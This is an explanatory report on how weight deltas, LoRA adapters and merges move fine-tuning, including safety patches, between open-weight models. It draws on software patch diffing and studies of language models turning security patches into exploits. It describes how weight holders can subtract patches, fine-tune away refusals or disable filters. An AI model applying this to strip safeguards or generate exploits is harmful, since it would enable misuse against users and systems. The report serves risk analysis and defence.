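# Weight updates that carry safety fixes or remove safeguards between open AI models

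## What weight updates, adapters and merged models are

A weight update is a change to the numbers inside an AI model that determine its behaviour. When a developer makes those numbers public, anyone can compute such a change, save it as a file, share it and add it to other models of the same kind. Some of these files make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, while others make it stop refusing them. Both kinds use the same arithmetic, nearly all of which is addition and subtraction.

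### Weights, checkpoints and learned refusals

A language model turns a prompt into text by passing it through many large tables of numbers, called matrices. These numbers are the model's weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. A complete saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of AI risks, uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, and notes that people can then use and modify them without the developer's oversight.

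Developers build these models in two stages, pretraining and post-training (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but not especially good at answering questions. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on example answers and human preferences to produce an instruct model. Any further training of an existing checkpoint is called fine-tuning, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune, so an instruct model is a fine-tune of its base model.

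Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly in the second stage. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, not in a separate list of forbidden topics, and further training can change it greatly. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on protecting code-writing models, reports the probability that a reply would open with one of 22 refusal phrases. Across five models, this probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 at first, and between 0.03 and 0.07 after fine-tuning on harmful material. Teaching refusals can take little data. The training set in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) had 160 examples: 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. The harmless half is presumably there to prevent over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests.

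The labels "base" and "instruct" are only a rough guide to whether a model refuses harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official Mistral release, complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests, according to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). Some base models already refuse. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) gives refusal rates of 97.5%, 47.5% and 29.5% for three base checkpoints on plainly harmful requests, and instruct training raised all three. Developers can also deliberately make a base model less likely to comply. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that a base model pretrained with regular safety reflections had an attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests it complied with) of 2.92%, against 9.89% for an ordinary one.

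### Deltas

A delta is the full set of changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, calculated by subtracting each starting weight from its fine-tuned counterpart. The two checkpoints must have the same shape so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Researchers use several names for a delta, including the common "task vector" and Lin and colleagues' "diff vector".

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in a base model and 0.62 in the instruct model that the developer trained from it. The delta is 0.62 − 0.50 = +0.12. The developer later releases a new base model in which the same weight is 0.53. Adding the old delta gives 0.53 + 0.12 = 0.65. Subtracting the delta from the old instruct model gives 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50, the weight's value in the old base model.

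The 0.50 is exact, apart from rounding, but the 0.65 is a guess. If the developer had put the new base model through the usual post-training, this weight might have ended at 0.66 or 0.58. The resulting model contains eight billion such guesses, and only testing can show whether it works. Applying a delta to a model or version other than its own is called porting, and Lin and colleagues tried it between successive versions of Llama.

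None of this needs the publisher's cooperation. A company that releases a base model and its instruct model has in effect released the delta too, because anyone with both checkpoints can subtract one from the other. The same is true of a safety patch, which is a delta or adapter meant to restore or strengthen safe behaviour. Once the patched and unpatched checkpoints are both public, anyone can work out how each weight changed.

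In *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025) used two gaming-class graphics cards to compress the difference between the public base and instruct checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B. For each weight they kept only the sign of the difference, plus a scaling factor for each row or column of a matrix. The resulting file was about 3 GB, 5.24 times smaller than the full checkpoint. The base model with the compressed delta averaged 70.23% on five tests of common sense and school science, slightly above the instruct model's 69.26%. Most of the difference between the two models on ordinary tasks therefore seems to fit into one bit per weight. None of the five tests measures refusals, so it remains open whether safety training survives compression this rough.

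### LoRA adapters

An uncompressed delta is as large as the model itself. The usual solution is to train a small delta from the start with low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021).

LoRA leaves a matrix W in the model unchanged and adds two thin matrices, A and B. B has as many rows as W but only a few columns. A has that same small number of rows, called the rank, and as many columns as W. Their product BA has the same shape as W and is the delta. The model computes with W + BA in place of W, with BA scaled by a constant. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves as it did before, and training adjusts only A and B.

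For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a full delta has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count. BA can represent only fairly simple changes to W, but Hu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning mostly makes simple changes. On GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI released in 2020, a rank of one or two was enough in matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

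A checkpoint of GPT-3 takes 350 GB. By using rank 4 and storing deltas for only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each task to 35 MB. A hundred specialised versions would then need about 354 GB in total, including one shared checkpoint, instead of 35 TB.

Such a file is an adapter. An operator can keep it separate and load it on top of the checkpoint, or fold it in by computing W + BA once and saving the result as an ordinary checkpoint. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers the original W, after which the operator can add a different adapter. Someone who receives only the folded checkpoint sees no adapter file and must subtract the original checkpoint to find the change.

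An adapter contains differences from one particular checkpoint and is of little use without it. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes verifying that checkpoint before an adapter is used. In its audit of three adapters intended for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the one for writing code failed because its declared starting point was version 0.1 of the same model. A name like "Mistral 7B adapter" is therefore not precise enough to identify the checkpoint an adapter needs.

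### Merging

Merging combines checkpoints or deltas by arithmetic on their weights, without any training. In its simplest form the merged model is

merged weights = base weights + λ × (α₁ × delta₁ + α₂ × delta₂ + …)

where each α sets how much one delta counts and λ scales the whole sum. To go back to the single weight at 0.50, suppose one fine-tune has moved it to 0.62 and another to 0.46. The deltas are +0.12 and −0.04. Adding both gives 0.58, and adding their average gives 0.54. The second fine-tune has partly undone the first at this weight, which is the basic difficulty of merging.

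The method is called task arithmetic and comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the delta of that fine-tuning from the original model lowered the share to 0.8% and barely reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A random change of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the delta's direction. The same subtraction could be applied just as easily to a delta that carries behaviour people want to keep.

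Adding deltas also worked. With eight image-recognition tasks, a model with two added deltas reached on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialised models, and a model with all eight reached 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues also searched Hugging Face, a public site where people share models and adapters, and found 427 checkpoints compatible with their text model. Adding the best match to a model already fine-tuned for the task raised average accuracy over four tasks from 78.1% to 78.6%, a small gain that required no further training.

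Results look weaker when the fine-tunes come from many unrelated makers. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took twelve public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models and merged them in varying numbers with six methods. Some of the newer methods try to prevent deltas from cancelling each other. TIES, for example, drops the smallest changes and any change whose sign disagrees with the consensus for that weight. Only plain task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, and mostly by less than 1%. The study measured overall performance on sixteen benchmarks, none of which tests for refusals, so a merge that leaves the average score alone can still change whether the model refuses.

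Sources differ on which models can be combined. Ilharco and colleagues write that a delta can be added to any model with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and sizes of matrices. *Model Merging* (2026) says that all the models in a merge must be fine-tunes of one base model. This second requirement is stricter because it concerns whether the result is any good, not just whether the addition is possible. Two models from separate pretraining runs can have matrices of identical shapes, but with the same position in a matrix serving a quite different function in each model.

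Checkpoints that descend from the same pretrained model form a model family. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another's weights; sharing its architecture or code is not enough. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including an IBM model with 146 descendants over five generations. The descendants are fine-tunes, adapters and quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Merges were much rarer. The map includes only relationships that uploaders recorded, so the true families are probably larger. The paper also found that the page describing a parent model is on average about twice as long as the page for its child, so people who download a derived model tend to get less information about it.

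Hugging Face (2026) reports in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that the hub held more than two million public models by March 2026 and its users were increasingly publishing their own fine-tunes and adapters.

### Honest operators and hostile holders

What a safety patch is worth depends on who controls the machine that runs the model.

In the first case, the operator is honest but some users are not. For example, a clinic runs an open-weight model with a medical adapter from a public hub, and its users can type anything but cannot change the weights. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting and reports that public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters. The danger comes from the adapter's publisher, who may have left out safety training through carelessness or on purpose. Across seven base models, the attack success rate was 69.8% with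 adapters trained only on specialist material, and 1.4% when safety examples were mixed into the training. The specialist material did not have to contain anything harmful to produce the higher rate, and the operator got no warning.

Arazzi and colleagues assume that a base model has no refusals to lose, so the adapter alone determines how safe the combination is. That assumption looks too strong, because three base checkpoints already refused between 29.5% and 97.5% of harmful requests. The gap between 69.8% and 1.4% does not depend on it, though, since both adapters were added to the same models. A safety patch can therefore do real good for an honest operator, who wants it, installs it and has no reason to remove it.

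If the person who holds the weights wants harmful output, they can fine-tune the model for harmful uses, remove protective code, or undo the earlier safety training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Filters that screen prompts and answers are separate programs, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it trivial for anyone with the weights to switch them off. The holder can also decline to install a safety patch, or subtract it. The remaining hope is to make safeguards hard to remove, ideally about as hard as retraining the model, but so far that has mostly failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed protections of this type.

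The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. This limits the risk when each user has to do the work alone, but less so when one skilled person can do it once and share the result as a small file. Keeping weights closed would prevent this, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open weights with spreading power more widely and making safety research easier. It also recommends judging open models by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning, which amounts to assuming from the start that someone hostile has the weights.

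How much a shared delta helps an honest operator or a hostile holder depends on whether it still works on a model other than the one it came from and, if so, whether that model then refuses more or less. Another question is what publishers can do about it, either through the form in which they release weights or by signing files so that downloaders can check where they came from.

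## How attackers learn from published software patches

Software companies have published security fixes for decades, and their experience is the closest guide to what happens when a developer publishes a safety fix for an open-weight model. A software patch removes a flaw from a program, which protects the people who install it but also shows everyone else where the flaw was.

### Patch diffing and the patch gap

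Patch diffing means comparing a program before and after a patch to find the flaw that the patch fixed. It is the software counterpart of subtracting one checkpoint from another. When the source code is public, the comparison is a list of changed lines. Microsoft ships Windows as compiled machine code, so an analyst needs tools that translate both versions into something readable and ignore differences caused only by rebuilding the program. According to Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), the comparison is still fairly easy because software makers change as little as they can when they fix a bug.

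Attackers can exploit a known flaw only on machines that have not been patched. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation. Security researchers call a flaw "N-day" if it is public but some machines still have it, and "zero-day" if the software's maintainers do not yet know about it. Historically, defenders had the advantage during the patch gap because turning a patch into an attack took specialists a long time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-day flaws took a month or more to exploit.

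Defenders also study patches. The people who found the flaw behind the Blaster worm refused to publish any details, so the Errata Security blogger, who was building detection rules for an intrusion-prevention product at the time, worked with colleagues to recover the details from the patch. Akamai's *Patch Wednesday* describes a system of language models that compares Microsoft's monthly updates with the previous versions and writes reports on the underlying flaws. The system succeeds more than 80% of the time with no human help. The paper's title plays on "Exploit Wednesday", the industry's name for the day after Microsoft's Patch Tuesday.

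### Generating exploits automatically in 2008

In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, asked whether a computer could do the attacker's part of this work alone. They start with a program P, its patched version P′ and a rule φ that classes any run of a program as safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input x for which

φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

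Any input that makes P break the rule counts as an exploit, whether it crashes the program, leaks a file or gives an attacker control of the machine.

The method relies on the fact that programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check on the input. In the paper's example, a program takes a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. The largest number it can store is 4,294,967,295, and anything above that wraps round to zero and counts up again. If the input is that largest number, which is odd, the program adds 3, gets 2, and reserves two bytes instead of the billions it needs. The patch checks that the result is larger than the input. Only three inputs fail this check, and those three are the exploits. An attacker who has found the new check therefore needs only a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations, to work out which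 inputs fail it.

Brumley and colleagues tried this on five Microsoft programs, using three ways of building the equations. None worked on all five programs, but at least one worked on each. The times below are for the fastest method that worked on each program and include comparing the two versions.

| Component | What the generated exploit did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Memory routine used by Internet Explorer | Crashed the browser; gave control after repeated attempts | 6.3 minutes |
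| Web server filter | Read files in protected folders | 28 seconds |
| Network protocol handler | Froze the whole system | 3.1 minutes |
| Windows graphics engine | Caused a crash; gave control after repeated attempts | 2.0 minutes |
| PNG image reader | Crashed the program; gave control after repeated attempts | 2.2 minutes |

As far as the researchers knew, nobody had published an exploit for the web server filter, the network handler or the image reader. The method covered only flaws that a programmer fixes by adding a check, so it could not handle a patch that simply enlarged the memory reserved for an input.

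Brumley and colleagues warned that this made Windows Update's staggered delivery of patches risky. Microsoft spread its downloads over time to avoid spikes in traffic, and an earlier study had found that about 24 hours passed before 80% of the computers it observed had checked for a new patch. The Slammer worm had reached most vulnerable machines within minutes, so someone who received a patch early could in principle attack most of the others before they had a chance to install it. They concluded that defenders should treat anyone with the patch as "armed with an exploit".

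They suggested three remedies and had doubts about each:

- The vendor could obscure the patch by changing so much code that the real fix is hard to find. But better comparison tools might see through this, and the extra code could slow the program down.
- The vendor could send out the patch in encrypted form and later broadcast a short key, so that everyone can install it at once. Machines that are offline would miss the key, and honest users would have to wait for a fix that they already hold.
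- The vendor could distribute patches faster, for example by letting users' computers pass them on to each other. Offline machines would again miss out, and it was unclear whether any such network could be fast enough.

### The objections

Security professionals mostly accepted the result but thought the alarm was excessive. Flake (2008), in *Patch obfuscation etc*, praised the solver but objected to the word "exploit". He thought the method only triggered flaws, and that using a flaw to take over a machine often takes long and painful work, especially on systems with modern memory protections. He also pointed out that all five flaws were simple. Errata Security's post divided the work of building an exploit into five steps and argued that the paper automated only the quickest one. A reader of Schneier's *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches* (2008) complained that a check added by a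 patch might have nothing to do with security. For example, the patch might lower the number of copies a customer can make of a song from four to three, and requesting four copies from the old version is not an attack.

These objections were fair about the headline but a little unfair to the paper. Brumley and colleagues defined "exploit" broadly and openly, and they tested each candidate on the unpatched program, which should catch cases like the song. Reading protected files on a web server is clearly a working attack. In three of the other four cases they gained control, though only by repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to be laid out as the exploit required.

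In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, Ollmann (2008) argued that building a reliable exploit generator would take skilled reverse engineers a lot of effort, and that they could already write exploits by hand fast enough to satisfy their employers. He called the chance that such a tool would change the threat landscape "pretty small". His prediction was reasonable in 2008, and it held for a long time.

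The proposed remedies were received less well than the finding. Encryption rests on the assumption that slow downloads cause the patch gap. In *Defenses Against Automated Patch-Based Exploit Generation*, Bambenek (2008) argued that the real delay comes from restarting machines, which businesses put off because it interrupts work. A computer could have both the patch and the key but remain unprotected until a restart at three in the morning. Encryption would then add a step for honest users without shortening their exposure. He preferred patches that need no restart, along with temporary workarounds that an organisation can deploy centrally. Flake said that encryption "does nothing", but he still preferred it to obscuring the patch. Users can't check that an obscured patch is not itself a back door, and the vendor would never learn when attackers had found a way to read it.

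Nobody had much to say against faster distribution.

### What language models changed

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far language models could get from a patch towards a working attack without human help. They graded triggering the flaw and exploiting it separately. The strongest model they tested was Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable. They switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models for the comparison.

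The experiment began with 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the public code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and no written description of the flaw. To pass the first stage, it had to produce a file that crashed the old version but not the patched one. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches, the first in about 12 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, the weakest of the six models at this stage, did it for two.

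The second stage came close to what the critics had asked for in 2008. Xiao and colleagues placed a random secret in a file that JavaScript code should never be able to reach, and counted an exploit only if it read the secret on the old version and failed on the patched one. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 produced two, and two other models produced one each. Mozilla released the fixes in the study to users a median of 19 days after publishing them. The tests covered only the JavaScript engine, which is usually just the first step in a real attack on a browser.

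Xiao and colleagues tested the models on 21 flaws that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw let a user with few rights gain more. The models had no source code, only the compiled files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short public notice. An attacker would have all of these on the day of release. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the 21 flaws, at a total cost of about $2,200. With eight of them, it got from an ordinary account to full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total or about $2,000 each. No other model gained full control through any of the flaws.

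Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these and gained full control through one rated "unlikely". Microsoft calibrated its ratings to human attackers, and these results suggest that a low rating is a poor reason to postpone a patch. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11, so Bambenek's point about restarts still holds. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which the study measured.

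Anthropic was testing its own model, and few people had access to it. Four months later, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported a similar experiment at the research group Epoch AI with the open-weight model GLM 5.3. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. GLM 5.3 compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, each time with a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that no patch had revealed. Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

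Open models are not far behind closed ones in cyber capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

Criminals have started doing this too. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a system that Google's threat intelligence team found on an exposed server. The system continuously compared popular web software before and after each patch, drafted an exploit when it found a likely flaw, and ran the exploit automatically. The server also held victims' data. Two months earlier, the same team wrote that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

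Attackers may not need a published patch to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public fix was available, working from a rough idea of what the flaw was about. If that is typical, hiding a patch's contents does little good once people know the patch exists.

### What carries over to model weights

Brumley and colleagues' definition fits models almost without change. P is the original checkpoint, P′ is the checkpoint with a safety patch, and φ is a judgement of whether a reply is harmful. The task is to find a prompt that P answers harmfully and P′ refuses. Because both checkpoints are public, anyone can run them side by side and look for such prompts. The delta is public too, but reading it directly is harder than reading changed code. A software patch may be one added line that contains the condition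 it checks, while fine-tuning typically moves a very large number of weights by small amounts, and no single change has an obvious meaning.

The analogy fails because a hostile holder of model weights already controls the machine that runs them. In every software case above, the attacker wants to get into someone else's computer. An old copy of Firefox on the attacker's own laptop is useful only for practice, and that practice is wasted once the target installs the patch. The holder of model weights already has the old checkpoint on disk, and it will keep giving the answers that the patch was meant to prevent. They can decline the patch or subtract it, and they need no exploit and face no deadline, so a developer gains nothing against them by publishing fixes faster.

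Open weights therefore never reach a point when every copy has been patched, as a browser does when its last user restarts it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts open weights, which nobody can recall, with closed models, which a company can patch after someone finds a way round their safeguards. The patch to a closed model never has to leave the company. One of Schneier's readers wrote in 2008 that Google could fix its online documents and spreadsheets instantly for the same reason.

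Reversing a software patch only restores the old program and its flaw, but a reversed weight patch is itself a delta that its holder could try to add to other models. It resembles the "toxic" delta that Ilharco and colleagues reversed. Software has no counterpart to this, so its history cannot show how serious the problem is.

The software lessons apply much better to honest operators. A clinic whose users cannot change its model's weights, for example, has a patch gap like that of any other machine the attacker does not control. Once a safety patch is public, a hostile user can compare the old and new checkpoints on their own computer, collect prompts that only the old one answers, and try them on the clinic's model. These prompts will probably work until the clinic installs the patch. Installing it quickly therefore matters, but this may be harder than updating a browser. A clinic that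 has added its own medical adapter needs to check that the patch still works with the adapter and that the model still answers medical questions. Even then, the patch only lowers the rate of harmful answers, whereas a good software patch completely closes the hole it targets.

Simultaneous release also applies to models, in a modified form. A developer who patches one model before its close relatives may show attackers how to attack the relatives, if prompts that worked on the old version also work on them. Ament and colleagues advise software projects to keep fixes private until they are ready to deploy. For a model developer, this would mean preparing patches for all affected versions, and warning the companies that host them, before publishing any patch. Encrypting the patch and releasing the key later looks no more useful for models than it did for Windows. If operators are slow to install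 patches because they are testing them, releasing the key to everyone at once does not make them faster.

Obscuring the patch looks worse for weights than for software. Flake worried that users could not tell an obscured fix from a back door. Users of model weights are already close to that position, since a delta that strengthens refusals and one that removes them are both just files of numbers. An operator can test how the patched model behaves, but has few other checks besides seeing which weights changed and by how much.

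It is safest for a developer to assume that someone will compare the updated model with the previous version, probably soon and probably using a model. The same caution applies to release notes, because a hostile user can learn where to start from a note that names the kind of request a patch now blocks. It matters most when an update is meant to delete private or dangerous data, since comparing the two versions may help an attacker recover that data.

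## Moving fine-tuning between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1

A delta can spread from one model to others only if it still works after porting. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who wanted to save money, not to study safety. Companies often release new base models, and repeating all of post-training for each one is expensive, so Lin and colleagues tried to reuse an old delta on a new base model. Their main test used the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, which share an architecture.

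### The formula and its assumption

The operation takes one subtraction and one addition per weight:

delta 3.0 = Llama 3.0 Instruct − Llama 3.0 base

new model = Llama 3.1 base + delta 3.0

The new model comes close to the official Llama 3.1 Instruct only if

Llama 3.0 Instruct − Llama 3.0 base ≈ Llama 3.1 Instruct − Llama 3.1 base.

Fine-tuning has to shift both versions in nearly the same way. Lin and colleagues expect this when a developer fine-tunes both versions with the same or similar data and methods.

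Some direct evidence supports the assumption. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Meta independently tried the same operation in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*. They also compared deltas by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two deltas point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The instruct deltas of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were notably similar, which they attributed to shared training data. The delta of a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on Llama 3.1 8B had almost no similarity to the official instruct delta for the same base. A delta's direction therefore seems to depend heavily on the training data, even when the starting point is identical.

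### What survived the move

Lin and colleagues ported deltas in both directions and ran six tests. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. ARC-C tests school science, GPQA tests postgraduate science, and MMLU tests general knowledge. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

| Test (8B models) | 3.1 base | 3.1 base + delta 3.0 | 3.1 Instruct (official) | 3.0 base | 3.0 base + delta 3.1 | 3.0 Instruct (official) |
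|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 55.6 | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| MATH | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 17.3 | 44.7 | 28.8 |
| ARC-C | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 83.0 | 82.4 |
| GPQA | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 64.9 |
| IFEval | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 34.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Adding the weight changes from Llama 3.0's fine-tuning to the Llama 3.1 base model, without further training, raised its GSM8K score from 56.6% to 79.8%, most of the way to the official instruct model's score. Its IFEval score rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, higher than the official model's.

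The ported model looks more like Llama 3.0 Instruct than Llama 3.1 Instruct, though. It scored 29.9% on MATH, against 28.8% for Llama 3.0 Instruct and 50.3% for Llama 3.1 Instruct. On MMLU it scored slightly below the base model it started from. It lacks whatever Meta improved in Llama 3.1's post-training, because the delta came from Llama 3.0.

An older base model can also gain much of the benefit of newer post-training. Lin and colleagues call this "backporting", after the software practice of adapting a new fix to an old version. It makes sense when the older base model is better at something, such as a particular language. Adding the Llama 3.1 delta to Llama 3.0 raised its MATH score to 44.7%, compared with 28.8% for Llama 3.0 Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version. The backported model matched or beat Llama 3.0 Instruct on five of the six tests but did clearly worse on GPQA.

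Cao and colleagues found the same pattern at a larger scale. They added the Llama 3 delta to the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model and got about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 instruct model's performance on average. The gap was much larger on some tests. On MATH, the ported 70B model scored 49.8%, close to the Llama 3 instruct model's 50.0% but well below the Llama 3.1 instruct model's 66.2%. On API-Bank, which tests the use of software tools, the ported 8B model scored 51.9%, compared with 48.9% for the Llama 3 instruct model and 82.1% for the Llama 3.1 instruct model.

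They also proposed predicting a ported model's score by adding the improvement that post-training brought to the old base model to the new base model's score. Across more than 500 measurements for each model size, this rule accounted for over 99% of the variation, but the tests differ so much in difficulty that almost any sensible rule would fit the scores closely. For the 8B model on IFEval, the rule gives 32.3 + 66.2 − 40.0 = 58.5, but the ported model scored 72.3. That error of about 14 points is large, and the rule could be as far off for refusal, which is also a single behaviour.

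The strength of the delta mattered less. Cao and colleagues multiplied the delta by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 before adding it, and most scores changed only gradually. The best results usually came from factors near 1.

A delta from a different organisation can work too. Lin and colleagues took deltas from three stages in the post-training of Tülu 3, a separately post-trained version of Llama 3.1, and applied them to Llama 3.0. Llama 3.0 scored 71.8% on GSM8K with the delta taken after training on example answers, 81.1% with the one taken after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 85.1% with the one taken after a last stage of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 itself scored 87.9%. Each stage added gains that transferred to Llama 3.0, including the preference stage, which is one of the stages where developers commonly teach refusals.

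### Specialised deltas and three languages

Many fine-tunes add a speciality to a model that already follows instructions. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct for each of three languages, using roughly 15,000 examples per language, and added the resulting deltas to Llama 3.1 Instruct. They tested the models on a translated version of MMLU.

| Model (8B) | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
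|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned on the language | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + ported delta | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

Scores rose by 15.5 points in Turkish and 4.7 in Malagasy but fell slightly in Sinhala. Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned older model, so the old delta did not help. Similarly, if a new release is already better at refusing certain requests than the patched old release was, the old safety patch may do nothing or make refusals slightly worse.

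Cao and colleagues ported a medical fine-tune from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 in the same way. On questions of clinical knowledge, the original fine-tune scored 94.3%, the ported one 89.4% and the ordinary Llama 3 Instruct 75.1%, so the ported model kept about three quarters of the fine-tune's gain over Instruct. It also followed instructions better than the original fine-tune, scoring 75.4% on IFEval against 52.3%.

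In another test, they trained the Llama 3.1 base models further on a document with information new to them, then added the official instruct delta. The resulting models answered 76.7% of questions about the document, while the ordinary instruct models answered none. Most general scores stayed close to the official model's, but at 8B the score for writing code fell from 69.5% to 60.4% and a score for tool use fell from 67.9% to 56.5%. Testing only general knowledge, where scores barely changed, would have missed these drops.

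### When porting fails

To find out when porting fails, Lin and colleagues needed versions whose history they knew, so they used OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from the first stage of pretraining, on general web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 training steps. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from a second stage, on selected web pages and specialist material, after 6,000 and 12,000 more steps.

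The researchers fine-tuned all five checkpoints on the same 220,000 maths examples and added each delta to each of the other four. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + delta from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + delta from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
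| + delta from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + delta from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| + delta from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Checkpoint 5 scored 65.5% in maths without a delta and 77.1% with the delta from checkpoint 4, which was higher than its score after direct fine-tuning. Adding the delta from checkpoint 1 lowered its score to 19.6%, even though that delta came from training on maths.

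Lin and colleagues conclude that porting works best between checkpoints whose weights are close, and that stronger models make better use of a ported delta. The first conclusion seems well supported. The second is hard to separate from the first, because the two strong checkpoints are also only 6,000 steps apart, while the three weak ones are about 300,000 steps apart. The number of steps doesn't fully explain the results either. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are also 6,000 steps apart, but the delta from 3 gave checkpoint 4 only 4.1 of the 11.2 points available from direct fine-tuning. Training switched to new data between them, which presumably changed the weights in a way that mattered more than the number of steps.

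The damage also depended on the test, so a model can score almost normally on one test while its score on another collapses. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, applying the delta from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 5 lowered the score only from 16.6% to 15.6%.

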